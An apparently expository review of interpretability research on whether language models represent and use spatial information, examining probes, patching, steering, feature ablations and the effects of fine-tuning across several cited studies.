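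*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account, in which the model updates its board and then uses the board to find legal moves. Neither the probes nor the edits show how it updates the board. Replaying a game in order can take 60 steps, and the model has only eight layers, so it may instead apply many local rules at once. One rule might be that if someone has played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably hold the opponent's discs. This is sometimes wrong, and other rules then have to outweigh it. On this reading, Othello-GPT uses a large collection of rules tied to particular squares rather than a general procedure for the game.

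The two accounts are compatible, since some local rules could compute the board state and others could use it. Any method that finishes in eight parallel steps will also look like many local checks when we examine its parts. The edits are good evidence that later layers use the board state, even if earlier layers compute it in a messy way. But we shouldn't expect rules tied to particular squares to work on a larger board, so the disagreement matters for how far the representation generalises.

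The model may also have a way to predict moves that doesn't depend on its representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about move 30, the model often had all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the complete board. Yet when they edited the board representation in 1,000 late positions, the predicted moves still changed to match. A successful edit therefore shows that a representation can affect the answer, but not that the model always needs it.

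### Moving cities on the internal map

Gurnee and Tegmark left open whether language models use the coordinates that probes find for real places. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, tested this on GPT-Neo (1.3 billion weights) and DeBERTa-v2 (1.5 billion). They trained probes to predict the coordinates of cities, then changed the models' hidden states to move the predicted location towards or away from the true one.

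In the first test, a separate classifier predicted each city's country from the model's last layer. Its accuracy rose when the edit moved cities towards their true locations and fell when the edit moved them away. Random changes had no effect. When the researchers gave Tokyo the coordinates of Buenos Aires, the scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan and its neighbours fell, though not enough to change the classifier's prediction.

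Editing towards the true coordinates adds outside information about the right answer. The researchers also trained the country classifier themselves. The test shows that a change in the coordinates persists to the last layer in a form that such a classifier can read, but the model itself may not use it.

The second test used GPT-Neo's own predictions. The prompt named a city and ended with "is located in the country of", and the researchers edited the last token of the city's name at layer 12. Moving cities towards their true locations raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. Moving them away lowered it by about 50 points, if we use the text to interpret the partly mislabelled figures. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already close to its best, so more accurate coordinates could hardly help.

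The size of the edits could also explain the difference. Each experiment used 80 steps. With a linear probe and squared error, steps towards the true location shrink as the error falls, while steps away from it keep growing. If each step away increased the error by 10%, 80 steps would multiply it by about 2,000. A hidden state moved that far may be useless for any task. To check for this, the next-word test needed a random edit of the same size and a question about the city unrelated to its location. Chen and colleagues left unrelated tasks to future work. It would be more persuasive if GPT-Neo answered "Argentina" when asked for Tokyo's country after an edit that moved Tokyo to Buenos Aires.

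### Removing a direction

The simplest way to test whether a model needs a direction is to remove it. If u is a probe's direction with length 1, and h is a hidden state, the edited state is

h′ = h − (h · u)u

For example, if h is (3, 1) and u is (0.6, 0.8), then h · u is 2.6. Subtracting 2.6 times u from h leaves (1.44, −1.08), which has no component along u. To remove several directions, researchers first make them perpendicular to one another and then subtract the component along each one.

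The usual control is to remove the same number of random directions. In a large model, this control is often too weak. In a hidden state with 4,096 dimensions, a random direction contains on average 1/4,096 of the squared length, while a probe's direction may contain far more. The control should therefore also include random edits that change the hidden state by as much as removing the probe's directions does.

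Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, compared removal with another intervention in a task where the correct internal variables are known. They trained small transformers on nested brackets, which must close in reverse order. After "([{", for example, the next closing bracket has to be "}". The main model had two layers with one attention head each, and hidden states of 64 numbers. It almost always predicted the right closing bracket, even when the matching brackets were at least ten tokens apart.

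Probes could partly read depth and distance from the hidden states. Depth is the number of brackets still open, and the correlation between its predicted and true values was 0.67. Distance is measured between two brackets in the tree that the nesting forms, and its correlation was 0.35. Removing the depth direction did not affect accuracy in harder versions of the task. The table shows how much the main model's accuracy on distant pairs changed, in percentage points, when the researchers removed directions that the distance probe used.

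| Directions removed | From the distance probe | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0 | −19.7 |
| 8 | −1.5 | −48.5 |
| 16 | −31.6 | −62.5 |
| 32 | −45.8 | −75.1 |

The model depended less on the probe's directions than on random ones, but it depended almost completely on one attention link. In the second layer, the token used to predict a closing bracket gave about 98% of its attention to the matching opening bracket. Blocking this link in the harder versions lowered performance by 96.7 points, while blocking a random link lowered it by 1.4.

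The model shouldn't need depth in this test, because the correct closing bracket depends on the type of the last open one, however many others are open. Depth matters only at the maximum nesting, when no further bracket may open, and the accuracy measure doesn't cover the choice of whether to open another bracket.

The evidence that the model does not use distance is weaker. The researchers fitted their probes to hidden states from the final layer, after attention to the matching bracket had already taken effect, so removing a direction there can seem harmless even if the model used it earlier. In a further experiment, they removed 8 of the same directions from the queries and keys that determine attention, and the attention weight on the matching bracket fell by 0.78. Sharma and colleagues accept that the attention mechanism probably uses these directions.

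Comparing the main link with a random one also favours the result, because a random link usually carries little attention and blocking it changes little. Blocking the main link shows that the model depends on the type of the matching bracket, but not how it finds that bracket. For a model trained on drawings, blocking attention to a shape could destroy performance in the same way, but this would not show whether the model represents the shape's position or recognises a familiar pattern.

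### Copying hidden states between prompts

Activation patching uses two prompts that differ in one spatial fact, such as which of two objects is on the left. Researchers run both prompts and store the hidden states. They then run the first prompt again, replace the hidden state of one token at one layer with the one from the second prompt, and check whether the answer switches. Unlike steering, this inserts a state that the model produced itself. As a control, they can copy hidden states between prompts that differ in layout but have the same answer, or copy the states of tokens that shouldn't matter.

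Patching can fail to change a model's output even when the model uses the patched information. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, chose moves on a grid. The researchers moved the agent or the goal, then copied hidden states between the original and changed grids at four places in the text, including the tokens for the whole grid. Copying a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 runs, but copying every layer always did. In a control where the best move was the same for both grids, the chosen move stayed the same all 144 times.

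The 456 failures don't show that the model ignores the grid, because a copy at one layer leaves the original positions in other layers, where later tokens can access them. When the copy comes after the model's written reasoning, that reasoning also still describes the original grid. The successes are weak evidence too, since copying all layers of the grid tokens is nearly the same as giving the model the other grid, and copying all layers of the last token also copies the answer.

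In the bracket patching experiment, copying the state at the closing position restored the right answer 0% of the time just before the second layer's attention step and 100% of the time just after it. Sharma and colleagues point out that the 100% was guaranteed, because nothing from other tokens can reach that position after the last attention step, so a copied state must produce the copied answer. The informative result is the 0%, which shows that the crucial information had not yet arrived before that step.

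Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026), in *Who Is Left of Whom?*, used patching to trace where such information travels. They studied three models that accept images, with 7 to 12 billion weights, and their text-only backbones. They gave the models a picture or description of three objects in a row or column and asked, for example, whether one object was to the left or right of another. In one set of prompt pairs, the two objects swapped places. In the other, the scene stayed the same but the question changed from "Is X left or right of Y?" to "Is Y left or right of X?"

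When the objects swapped places, copying the scene's tokens worked best in early layers, copying the objects' names in the question worked best in middle layers, and copying the last token worked best in late layers. For the text-only backbones, copying the names in the description restored the right answer in up to 73% of cases. Role reversal served as a control because the scene comes before the question, so its hidden states are identical in both prompts and copying them should have no effect. The measured effect was close to zero.

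To check that the stages were connected, Song and colleagues also copied the scene tokens and measured how the location information at the objects' names in the question changed. That information shifted in the expected direction in every model, with both text and pictures. They kept only pairs on which the model favoured the right answer both times, so the result describes how models succeed and may not explain their errors.

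### Steering an object instead of a word

The main worry with steering, as in the "above" and "below" experiment in the previous section, is that the added direction only makes an answer word more likely. Song and colleagues used a design that makes this explanation less plausible. They subtracted the average hidden state for objects of the same colour and shape from each object's hidden state, then averaged the results over many objects at each position. The difference between the "left" and "right" averages gave them a location direction.

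They then steered the two objects' names in the question. If the first object was on the right and the second on the left, they added "left minus right" to the first name and "right minus left" to the second. These edits are equal and opposite, so if adding "left minus right" merely promoted the word "left" wherever it was added, the two effects should roughly cancel. The table shows, for the best layer, the percentage of cases in which the model's preference switched to the answer for the swapped layout.

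| Model and input | LLaVA-1.6 | InternVL3.5 | Pixtral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image model, picture | 75.0 | 93.8 | 87.5 |
| Image model, text | 53.6 | 87.0 | 82.3 |
| Text-only backbone, text | 47.4 | 65.1 | 46.4 |

Random directions of the same length, directions from shuffled labels and directions at right angles had much weaker effects. The descriptions listed objects in both orders, and the labels were based on position in the scene, so order of mention can't easily explain the result. This is some of the best evidence that text-only models use locations described in a prompt. The effect was larger after image training, but that may be because the trained models were easier to steer rather than because they represented the layout better.

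The same group found a second direction, for an object's role in the question. When they strengthened it on What'sUp, a set of photographs, models more often gave opposite and correct answers to a question and its reversal. For Pixtral's backbone, which received the scenes as text, the rate rose from 50.0% to 58.8%. A bias towards one answer word couldn't produce that improvement. But LLaVA-1.6's accuracy on text fell from 66.3% to 65.1%.

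Successful steering doesn't prove that researchers have found the direction the model itself uses. *MetaOthello* (2026) examines transformers trained on more than one version of Othello's rules. Probe directions from the classic rules worked about as well for editing boards in another version as that version's own directions, even though the two sets were only moderately similar. A large edit can work even when its direction is inexact. If two directions are 60° apart, adding 5 units along one also adds 2.5 units along the other. *MetaOthello* uses a strength of 5 at every layer and acknowledges that this may be more than necessary.

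Evidence that a model uses spatial information is stronger when an edit changes one ability and spares another. In the taxi model trained on random walks, Beckmann and colleagues found a circular pattern that encodes the direction to the destination. When they fixed it to north or south, the taxi headed that way, with a typical deviation of 18° over 12 moves across all the directions they tested. When they removed it, the model still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations, whereas general damage would have affected both abilities. They also changed the taxi's position in the model's internal representation to an intersection next to its destination. For 99.3% of the intersections they could test, the model's next turn was then correct in at least one case, though one success per intersection is a lenient standard.

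### Three kinds of spatial task

An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, combined probes, patching and sparse autoencoders in one study of general-purpose language models. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, as a base model and as a chat model, and the chat version of Llama-3-8B. None had any fine-tuning on the tasks. There were three kinds of question:

- **Relations:** given facts such as "D is behind C", where is one object relative to another?
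- **Heading:** after a series of turns, which way are you facing?
- **Position:** after a series of moves, reflections, rotations and scalings, what are your coordinates?

The researchers wrote 2,000 training and 200 test questions of each kind in English, Chinese and Arabic. The model had to choose one of four answers with a single token, without written reasoning. Linear probes predicted the relative position, the heading or the final coordinates. Here are the results in the order English, Chinese, Arabic:

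| Model | Task | Accuracy (%) | Best probe R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 base | Relations | 50 / 40 / 40 | 0.31 / 0.21 / 0.17 |
| | Heading | 23 / 24 / 25 | about 0 |
| | Position | 56 / 58 / 47 | 0.17 / 0.16 / 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5 chat | Relations | 49 / 48 / 31 | 0.37 / 0.24 / 0.26 |
| | Heading | 28 / 28 / 26 | about 0 |
| | Position | 62 / 53 / 58 | 0.40 / 0.46 / 0.42 |
| Llama-3 chat | Relations | 4 / 0 / 4 | 0.38 / 0.25 / 0.27 |
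| | Heading | 2 / 3 / 3 | about 0 |
| | Position | 2 / 0 / 1 | 0.39 / 0.35 / 0.35 |

Llama-3's accuracy is a poor measure of its spatial ability. Guessing would score 25%, so a model that scores 0% to 4% is probably not producing an answer letter at all. Probes on Llama-3 did about as well as those on the Qwen chat model. An and colleagues argue that models encode spatial information without using it reliably, but Llama-3's low accuracy despite its probe results may just be due to a problem with the answer format.

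The R² for relations is also weaker evidence than it seems. Each fact places a new object one step from a randomly chosen earlier one, so we could estimate how far right the last object lies by subtracting the count of "left" from the count of "right". With 3 to 10 facts, about two-fifths of the steps lie on the path between the two objects in the question. If the relations are random, the R² of this estimate equals that share, about 0.4, which matches the best probe. The study reports no text baseline, so its probe may be picking up a count of direction words.

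Some of the published figures also conflict. The text gives the Qwen chat model's best R² for position in English as about 0.25 near layer 16, while the table gives 0.402 at layer 20. The reported best layer for the Qwen base model's relation and position probes is 31, but Qwen2.5-7B has only 28 layers. Those rows may come from another model, possibly Llama-3-8B, which has 32. For the position task, Llama-3 and the Qwen base model each have identical Chinese and Arabic entries on every measure, which suggests a copying error.

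For patching, the researchers changed one operation in a position question, such as "move left" to "move right", and copied hidden states from the altered prompt into the model's run on the original. The answers shifted towards the altered route, most strongly when the states came from layers 14 to 18 and hardly at all when they came from the final layers. The researchers conclude that spatial information affects behaviour but doesn't last until the model answers. However, copying the last token's full state after the final layer would have to produce the altered prompt's answer. The weak effect in the final layers therefore suggests that they copied the states of other tokens, which have little opportunity to affect the answer that late. The researchers don't report which tokens they used or how many answers changed.

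### Switching off features

To ablate a sparse autoencoder's features, researchers set the chosen ones to zero, rebuild the hidden state from the rest and run the remaining layers of the model on it. The rebuilt state is never exact, so they should first measure the model's accuracy with every feature left on. For comparison, they also need to ablate equally active features that aren't spatial, and to test the model on an unrelated task.

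An and colleagues report that removing the top spatial features reduced accuracy by 14.5% on position questions and 29% on heading questions, while removing non-spatial features had a negligible effect. The heading result is hard to believe. The highest accuracy on that task was 28%, so a drop of 29 percentage points is impossible. A relative drop of 29% would take the model from 56 correct answers out of 200 to about 40, fewer than the 50 expected from guessing. The probes also detected no heading information to remove. A score below chance could mean that the edit sometimes stopped the model from choosing a letter.

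The position result is more plausible, because accuracy there was well above chance. But the researchers ranked features by their estimated influence on the output before removing them. Removing high-influence features will usually do more damage than removing others, whether or not they represent space. A fairer control would remove non-spatial features with the same estimated influence.

The features may also reflect the training text more than the model. Each autoencoder learned about 115,000 features from 300,000 to 420,000 tokens of the task prompts, or three to four tokens per feature. Nagar and Tan trained their autoencoders on general text instead, because earlier work had found that autoencoders trained on narrow data can produce clean-looking features that mirror the data.

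An and colleagues take the 12% to 18% overlap between the features for different tasks as a sign that the model has no unified representation of space. The most influential features also differed more across languages than the most frequently active ones did. However, spatial features made up only 3% to 5% of the total, so two random selections of that size would share only 3% to 5% of their members. The overlap between tasks therefore seems higher than chance would predict, perhaps only because their prompts have words in common. A direct test would be to switch off the features found for relations and ask the model about positions. If accuracy fell on both tasks but not on equally difficult unrelated questions, the two tasks would probably depend on shared spatial information.

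## Whether fine-tuning changes how a model navigates

An and colleagues' probes decoded positions better from a chat model than from its base version. Chat training may have improved an internal map, the chat model may only have handled the question format better, or any further training might have had the same effect. To find out what spatial fine-tuning does, we have to run the earlier sections' tests on both the fine-tuned model and its backbone, keeping everything else the same.

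### Comparing a model with its backbone

Giving a backbone and its fine-tuned version identical prompts can put the backbone at a disadvantage, because it may not know the prompt's format. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compared how often six backbones and their fine-tuned versions abandoned a correct answer when the prompt hinted at a wrong one. In chat format, fine-tuning seemed to make four of the models more suggestible. But four of the six backbones could barely answer questions in chat format, so they had few correct answers to abandon. When both versions read plain text, the increase disappeared or reversed in three of the four models that had shown it. A maze study could make a similar mistake if its backbone has never seen the required answer format. Including solved examples in the prompt would help show whether the backbone is unable to navigate or just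 unfamiliar with the format.

To compare hidden states, we fit one probe on the backbone and another on the fine-tuned model, using the same prompts, token and layer. We then apply the backbone's probe to the fine-tuned model without refitting it.

| Backbone's probe on the backbone | New probe on the fine-tuned model | Backbone's probe on the fine-tuned model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
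| High | High | High | Training left the information where it was |
| High | High | Low | The information survived but moved to other directions |
| Low | High | Low | Training made the position readable |
| High | Low | Low | Training weakened the information or made it non-linear |

As with probes transferred between text formats, it's worth checking correlations as well as R².

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) took probes that classify statements as true or false from base models and applied them to the tuned versions. On the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, the tuned model's own probe classified 94.7% of statements about cities correctly, and the base model's probe classified 95.9% correctly. The direction associated with refusing harmful requests did not transfer. Removing the tuned model's own refusal direction reduced refusals from 98% to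 1%, but removing the base model's left them at 95%. The same training can therefore preserve one direction and replace another, so we can't assume either outcome for directions that encode position. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) examines four model families and, unusually, includes a text baseline. As its title indicates, a probe can still work after training has rotated the hidden states.

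Researchers can also patch hidden states from one model into the other while both read the same prompt. Du and colleagues found that patches from the backbone almost always worked in the fine-tuned model, but patches in the other direction often failed. They infer that training kept the backbone's representations of facts usable and added new ones.

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) used patching to explain why fine-tuning on arithmetic made Llama-7B better at tracking which object was in which box. They told the model what was in each of seven boxes, with sentences such as "The apple is in box F", and asked about one of the boxes. The original model was right 66% of the time, while two copies fine-tuned only on arithmetic were right 82% of the time.

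Fine-tuning mostly strengthened a method that Llama-7B already used. The researchers found 72 attention heads in Llama-7B that could do the task without the others. These heads mainly tracked where in the text the right object appeared. In the models fine-tuned on arithmetic, the same 72 heads reached 72% and 73% accuracy. The full circuits in those models had about 175 heads, but the extra heads did the same kind of work. When the researchers copied the outputs of the heads that fetch the object's name from an arithmetic model into Llama-7B, its accuracy rose to the fine-tuned level.

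This is also a good reason to include a comparison model fine-tuned on a non-spatial task. If Prakash and colleagues had trained Llama-7B on mazes and seen the same 16-point rise, they might have credited it to better spatial representations. The comparison model should get the same number of examples and training steps, the same learning rate and, as far as possible, the same answer format. Changes that appear in both models are then poor evidence of spatial learning.

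### Random walks and shortest paths

In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) compared navigation models before and after fine-tuning. They trained GPT-2 small, a 12-layer transformer with 124 million weights, on text describing walks through 4×4 grids. Each node has a random two-letter name, so a walk reads like "ab EAST cd SOUTH ef". The names change with every sequence, so the model can't memorise where a name belongs and has to work out the layout from the moves.

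They trained three models:

- **The walk model** learned to continue random walks of 120 steps.
- **The path model** read a walk that visited all 16 nodes exactly once, then wrote a shortest path between two of them.
- **The fine-tuned path model** was the path model after further training on shortest paths, but with random walks of 10 to 50 steps as the description of the grid.

| Model | 4×4 grids | 5×5 grids |
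|---|---|---|
| Walk model | Over 96% of next steps, after at least 30 steps | 98.3% of next steps |
| Path model | 100% of paths | 3.6% of edge-to-edge paths |
| Fine-tuned path model | Over 97% of paths | 42.2% of all paths, 78% of edge-to-edge paths |

The edge-to-edge paths need four moves in the same direction, which is impossible on a 4×4 grid. Fine-tuning raised success on these paths from 3.6% to 78%, but the fine-tuned model solved only 17.4% of paths on 6×6 grids. The original path model also failed completely when the walk that described the grid was a different length from the walks in training.

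We can't compare the walk model's 98.3% directly with the path scores. The walk model had to predict one legal step, and several are usually legal, whereas a path fails if any of its steps is wrong. A model that got each step right 98.3% of the time would get about 93% of four-step routes right. Finding a shortest route is also harder than making a legal move.

The walk model's accuracy fell and then recovered as walks got longer. It was 100% after two or three steps, 71% after about 11, and above 96% after 30. Baumgartner and colleagues interpret this as a change of strategy. On short walks, the model tends slightly to reverse its last move, which is always legal. As the walk gets longer, this tendency fades and the model starts to use a map. Part of the dip may have a simpler cause, which is that after 11 steps many nodes are still unvisited and no model could predict their random names.

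### A map in one model and not the others

In the walk model, the R² of a linear probe for a node's coordinates rose from 0.15 at layer 1 to about 0.93 at layer 8, where the typical error was about 0.3 cells. The probe's directions for the two axes were almost perpendicular.

The study reports no text baseline, but we can estimate one by counting direction words, as with An and colleagues' relation questions. The count gives only the difference between the current column and the starting column. After a long walk from a random start, these two columns are nearly independent, so the count explains about half the variance of the current column. An R² of 0.93 is well above that, so the model probably also encodes where the walk lies relative to the grid's edges.

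The researchers compared the two path models using principal component analysis, which plots hidden states along the directions in which they vary most, and didn't report probe scores for either. The path model gave nearly identical hidden states to nodes that mirrored each other across the middle of the grid. The fine-tuned model showed a noisy grid up to the middle layers, which collapsed into columns by layer 12. So fine-tuning changed the representation and made it look more spatial in the earlier layers. But such a plot can miss coordinates that account for little of the variance, so fitting the same probe to all three models would have compared them better.

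Next, the researchers tested when the models stopped needing the direction words. They set the hidden states of all earlier direction words to zero at the input to one layer, but kept the node names and the latest direction. If the model has already moved the information elsewhere by that layer, this should not hurt its performance.

They tested the walk model on closed loops, such as "aa NORTH bb WEST cc SOUTH dd EAST", where the next node is "aa". On loops of 4 to 12 moves, accuracy was near zero when they removed the directions in early layers and 100% when they removed them at layer 8 or later. The probe's score also peaked at layer 8. On loops of two moves, which only require going back to the previous node, accuracy recovered fully by layer 2.

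The path models recovered their accuracy on shortest paths gradually, without such a jump, and they still depended on the direction words in all 12 layers. The fine-tuned model depended on those words just as the model it came from did.

Baumgartner and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning adapted the representations to less orderly walks without fundamentally changing the computation. They argue that the walk model builds and uses a map, while both path models keep calculating positions from the sequence of moves. If they are right, fine-tuning can make a model generalise much better, and make its hidden states look more like a grid, without changing how it navigates. Most people would take either change as a sign that the model had learned a map.

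The evidence that the method stayed the same is weaker than the evidence that behaviour improved. The ablation tested the walk model on loops and the other models on shortest paths. In the walk model, short loops recovered at layer 2 and longer ones around layer 8, so an average over both would also have risen gradually. The path models' curves may be gradual for the same reason, since they combine paths of different lengths. A path model might also store part of its map at the direction words, for instance that "cd" is east of "ab", and zeroing those words would then delete that part of the map.

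The jump in the walk model doesn't prove that it has a map either. If the answer was already represented at the latest direction word by layer 8, removing the earlier direction words would make no difference, regardless of how the model found it. The probe result makes a map the more likely explanation. Baumgartner and colleagues acknowledge that their causal analysis focuses on the walk model and doesn't explain why the path models fail.

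The models differ in their training objective as well as their data. The walk model learned to predict the whole walk, but the path models were rewarded only for the path they wrote at the end. Either difference could explain why only the walk model formed a clear map. To separate them, researchers could fine-tune the path model to continue random walks, or train a path model on random walks from the start. These experiments also used only a small model and tiny grids. A large language model may already have several ways to navigate before fine-tuning, in which case fine-tuning could change how it navigates just by favouring a different one.

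### A thin layer over existing abilities

An older view holds that fine-tuning mostly makes a small addition to what a model can already do. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) call this addition a "wrapper" in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. In one experiment, they trained small transformers to count letters, mostly a's, and then fine-tuned them to count b's. In some of the fine-tuning datasets, every string had exactly one more b than a, so a model could find the number of b's by counting the a's and adding one.

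Several tests suggested that the models did this. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, removing just 5 to 15 neurons made the models better at counting a's and worse at the new task. Linear probes could still read the number of a's from the hidden states. The edge rule could be a similar wrapper. The backbone may already detect that a # follows a star, and fine-tuning would then only have to connect this to the word "left".

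Jain and colleagues also fine-tuned story-writing models to avoid plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. In one version, the share of stories with a twist rose from 12% to 56% in 30 steps. A model whose original training contained no twists also started at 12% but reached only 31%. The ability to write twists seems to have survived the first fine-tuning.

*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a version of this view as dominant, and some recent evidence supports it. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama backbone on about 200 ordinary chat examples, none of which hinted at a wrong answer. In chat format, the resulting model followed such hints at least as often as a model fine-tuned on 939,000 examples. Copying the backbone's query and output weights for the relevant heads into a fine-tuned model hardly changed its behaviour, so the difference between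 the models must lie elsewhere.

Reinforcement learning strengthened the influence of hints in 12 of 13 comparisons. For two models, the researchers swapped the attention patterns of six middle layers between the versions before and after reinforcement learning. When the hints suggested an answer, the swap moved each version's behaviour 61% to 73% of the way to the other's. The same swap could show whether the attention changes in the Purdue models affect their answers.

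Fine-tuning does not always add just a thin layer. Jain and colleagues found that it damaged the model's old counting ability when they used a higher learning rate and the model had rarely been trained on the new task before. Their higher rate was a tenth of the original one. Baumgartner and colleagues used the same ratio for the path model, so its old method was not certain to survive.

How many layers fine-tuning changes also depends on the task. *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (Merchant, Rahimtoroghi et al., 2020) found that training BERT to answer questions about a text mainly changed the top layers, while training it to analyse the grammatical structure of sentences changed the model from about layer 4 or 5 of 12 upward. When BERT was trained to answer questions or to judge whether one sentence follows from another, its representations changed most on text that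 resembled the training data. A study that compared a maze model with its backbone only on ordinary sentences could therefore miss most of the effect of the maze training.

Even on the right prompts, a general measure of similarity may miss the change. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning left the overall geometry of the hidden states largely intact but substantially changed their features, which were extracted with sparse autoencoders trained before the fine-tuning.

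### Features that turned towards spatial content

In *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to look for spatial changes. They compared Llama-3.1-8B with LLaVA-More, a version of it trained to accept images. They took autoencoders for the text model, trained them further on LLaVA-More's hidden states, and measured how far each feature's direction turned. They then kept the features that responded to visual input and were in the quarter that turned most, about 5% of more than a million.

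Within this group, they looked for features that were active more often on spatial questions, such as those containing "left" or "behind". They discarded any that stopped responding when a general request to describe the objects' positions replaced the question. Finally, they removed one feature's direction at a time and measured the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Relation the feature encodes | Questions about that relation | General questions about images | Same relation, random feature removed |
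|---|---|---|---|
| Above | −15.5 | −0.1 | −0.9 |
| Across from | −12.8 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| Below | −11.2 | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| At the right side of | −10.2 | −0.3 | −1.7 |
| Left of | −9.1 | −0.4 | −1.0 |
| Beside | −8.0 | −0.3 | 0.0 |

Removing single features has large effects that are specific to spatial questions, so the model probably uses these features. What they represent is less certain. The researchers removed them only from the text tokens, so a feature for "above" might help the model understand the question without helping it locate the objects. The filter makes it less likely that the features simply detect words, but the replacement request was itself about positions.

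It is also unclear how much of the turning came from the image training, because the autoencoders had to adapt to new text as well as to a new model, and new text alone could turn some features. Training them further on the original Llama's hidden states for the same questions would show how much the text alone turns them. The 5% figure also depends on the researchers' thresholds, one of which always selects the quarter of features that turned most, however little they turned.

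Still, fine-tuning doesn't seem to have made only a superficial change near the output. The changed features were concentrated in the middle layers, as were the attention heads that seemed to activate the spatial features. But the study covers only one model, and learning to accept images is a bigger change than learning to solve text mazes.

### Shaping spatial hidden states during training

If ordinary fine-tuning doesn't reliably produce a map, researchers can try to train one directly. In *Uncovering and Shaping the Latent Representation of 3D Scene Topology*, Wang and Gao (2026) added a penalty to the loss of models that answer questions about images and video. They had found that these models confuse an object's position with its appearance. Shuffling the objects' colours changed 41.0% of one model's answers about distances, almost as many as scrambling their positions did (48.6%).

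They first remove the part of each object's hidden state that encodes features such as colour and shape. The penalty then applies to what is left:

loss = language loss + λ × ½ Σ wᵢⱼ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖², with wᵢⱼ = exp(−dᵢⱼ²/2τ²)

Here hᵢ and hⱼ are the remaining hidden states of two objects, dᵢⱼ is the distance between the objects in the scene, and τ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. If τ is 1, the weight is 0.61 for objects one unit apart and 0.01 for objects three units apart. The penalty therefore mainly pulls the hidden states of neighbouring objects together. Giving every object the same hidden state would reduce the penalty to zero, but the model could no longer distinguish the objects, which would increase the language loss.

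Wang and Gao fine-tuned two models for 500 steps on artificial scenes of coloured shapes, changing only the middle layers. They then tested them on two benchmarks of real scenes:

| Model | Benchmark | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | VSI-Bench | 29.3% | 35.6% |
| | MindCube | 41.3% | 48.3% |
| InternVL3-8B | VSI-Bench | 36.7% | 42.4% |
| | MindCube | 45.2% | 51.7% |

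Task scores did improve, by about 6 to 7 points. Elsewhere, the paper gives Qwen's VSI-Bench score with the penalty as 33.6%, but the model's scores on the ten tasks average 35.9%, so the higher figure is probably right. Qwen's largest gain was 12.1 points, on easy questions about relative direction, while its object counting did not improve. A similar method based on distances in the flat image gave no overall benefit, which suggests that the choice of distances matters.

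The improvement depends on the strength of the penalty. Qwen did best on VSI-Bench with λ = 3 and InternVL with λ = 1, and at λ = 9 both did worse than with ordinary fine-tuning. Wang and Gao report results for the best settings, which probably makes the VSI-Bench gains look somewhat larger than they would be with a strength chosen in advance. They also don't report results for the original models without fine-tuning. If training on coloured shapes made those models worse at real scenes, the penalty may have prevented some of the damage without adding a new ability.

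We also don't know whether the models answer better because their hidden states are arranged more like the scene. In a steering test, Wang and Gao moved an object's hidden state along a spatial direction, and a probe's estimate of the object's position shifted accordingly. This shows that the probe uses that direction, but the model may not. They could test this by steering the model in the same way, both before and after training with the penalty, and checking whether its answers about left and right change.

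Other groups train navigation models on extra spatial targets. *StageVLN* (2026) trains a model to predict how far its view has turned and how much of the route it has completed, then removes the parts used for this training before the model is deployed. *FINE* (2026) uses information about landmarks further along the route. When the researchers shuffled these future targets, training failed to converge, so the additional loss alone could not have produced the improvement. Wang and Gao could run a similar control by calculating their penalty from shuffled object positions. If the models improved nearly as much, the spatial arrangement could not be the main reason for the gains.

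## Whether places learned in fine-tuning join what the model already represents

Someone who learns how far a new café is from three familiar places can mark it on a map and work out its direction from home. Similarly, if a language model has a single representation of space that it uses for every spatial question, fine-tuning it on one kind of question about a new place should enable it to answer the other kinds. If it can't, it has probably stored the place in a form it can use only for the kind of question it was trained on.

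Park, whose broad definition of a world representation appeared in the first section, ran this test on small transformers trained from scratch.

### A world of numbered cities

The world consisted of 5,075 real cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, placed on a flat map measured in tenths of a degree. Each city had a random number for a name, so the name gave no hint of its location. The models never saw coordinates. They learned from statements such as this one, in which the two cities are 76.9 degrees apart on the map:

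```
dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769
```

There were seven tasks. Park first trained separate models on each one and plotted their hidden states for the cities:

| Task | Question | Arrangement of the cities |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | How far apart are two cities? | Threads |
| Triangle area | How large is the triangle between three cities? | Arcs |
| Angle | What angle do three cities form? | A flat sheet |
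| Compass | In which of eight directions does one city lie from another? | Separate clusters |
| Inside | Does a city lie inside the shape formed by others? | A diffuse cloud |
| Perimeter | How long is the outline of a shape formed by cities? | Often a flat sheet |
| Crossing | Do two lines between cities cross? | None, because the model failed to learn the task |

A linear probe could recover the coordinates with an R² close to 1 for the six tasks that the models learned, so the probe scores did not reflect the large differences between the arrangements.

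To compare the arrangements, Park used CKA (centered kernel alignment), the similarity measure from the earlier experiments with noisy labels. After centring each model's hidden states on their average, we multiply the hidden states of every pair of cities entry by entry and sum the products. This gives one table of similarities per model, K and L, and

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ ÷ √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

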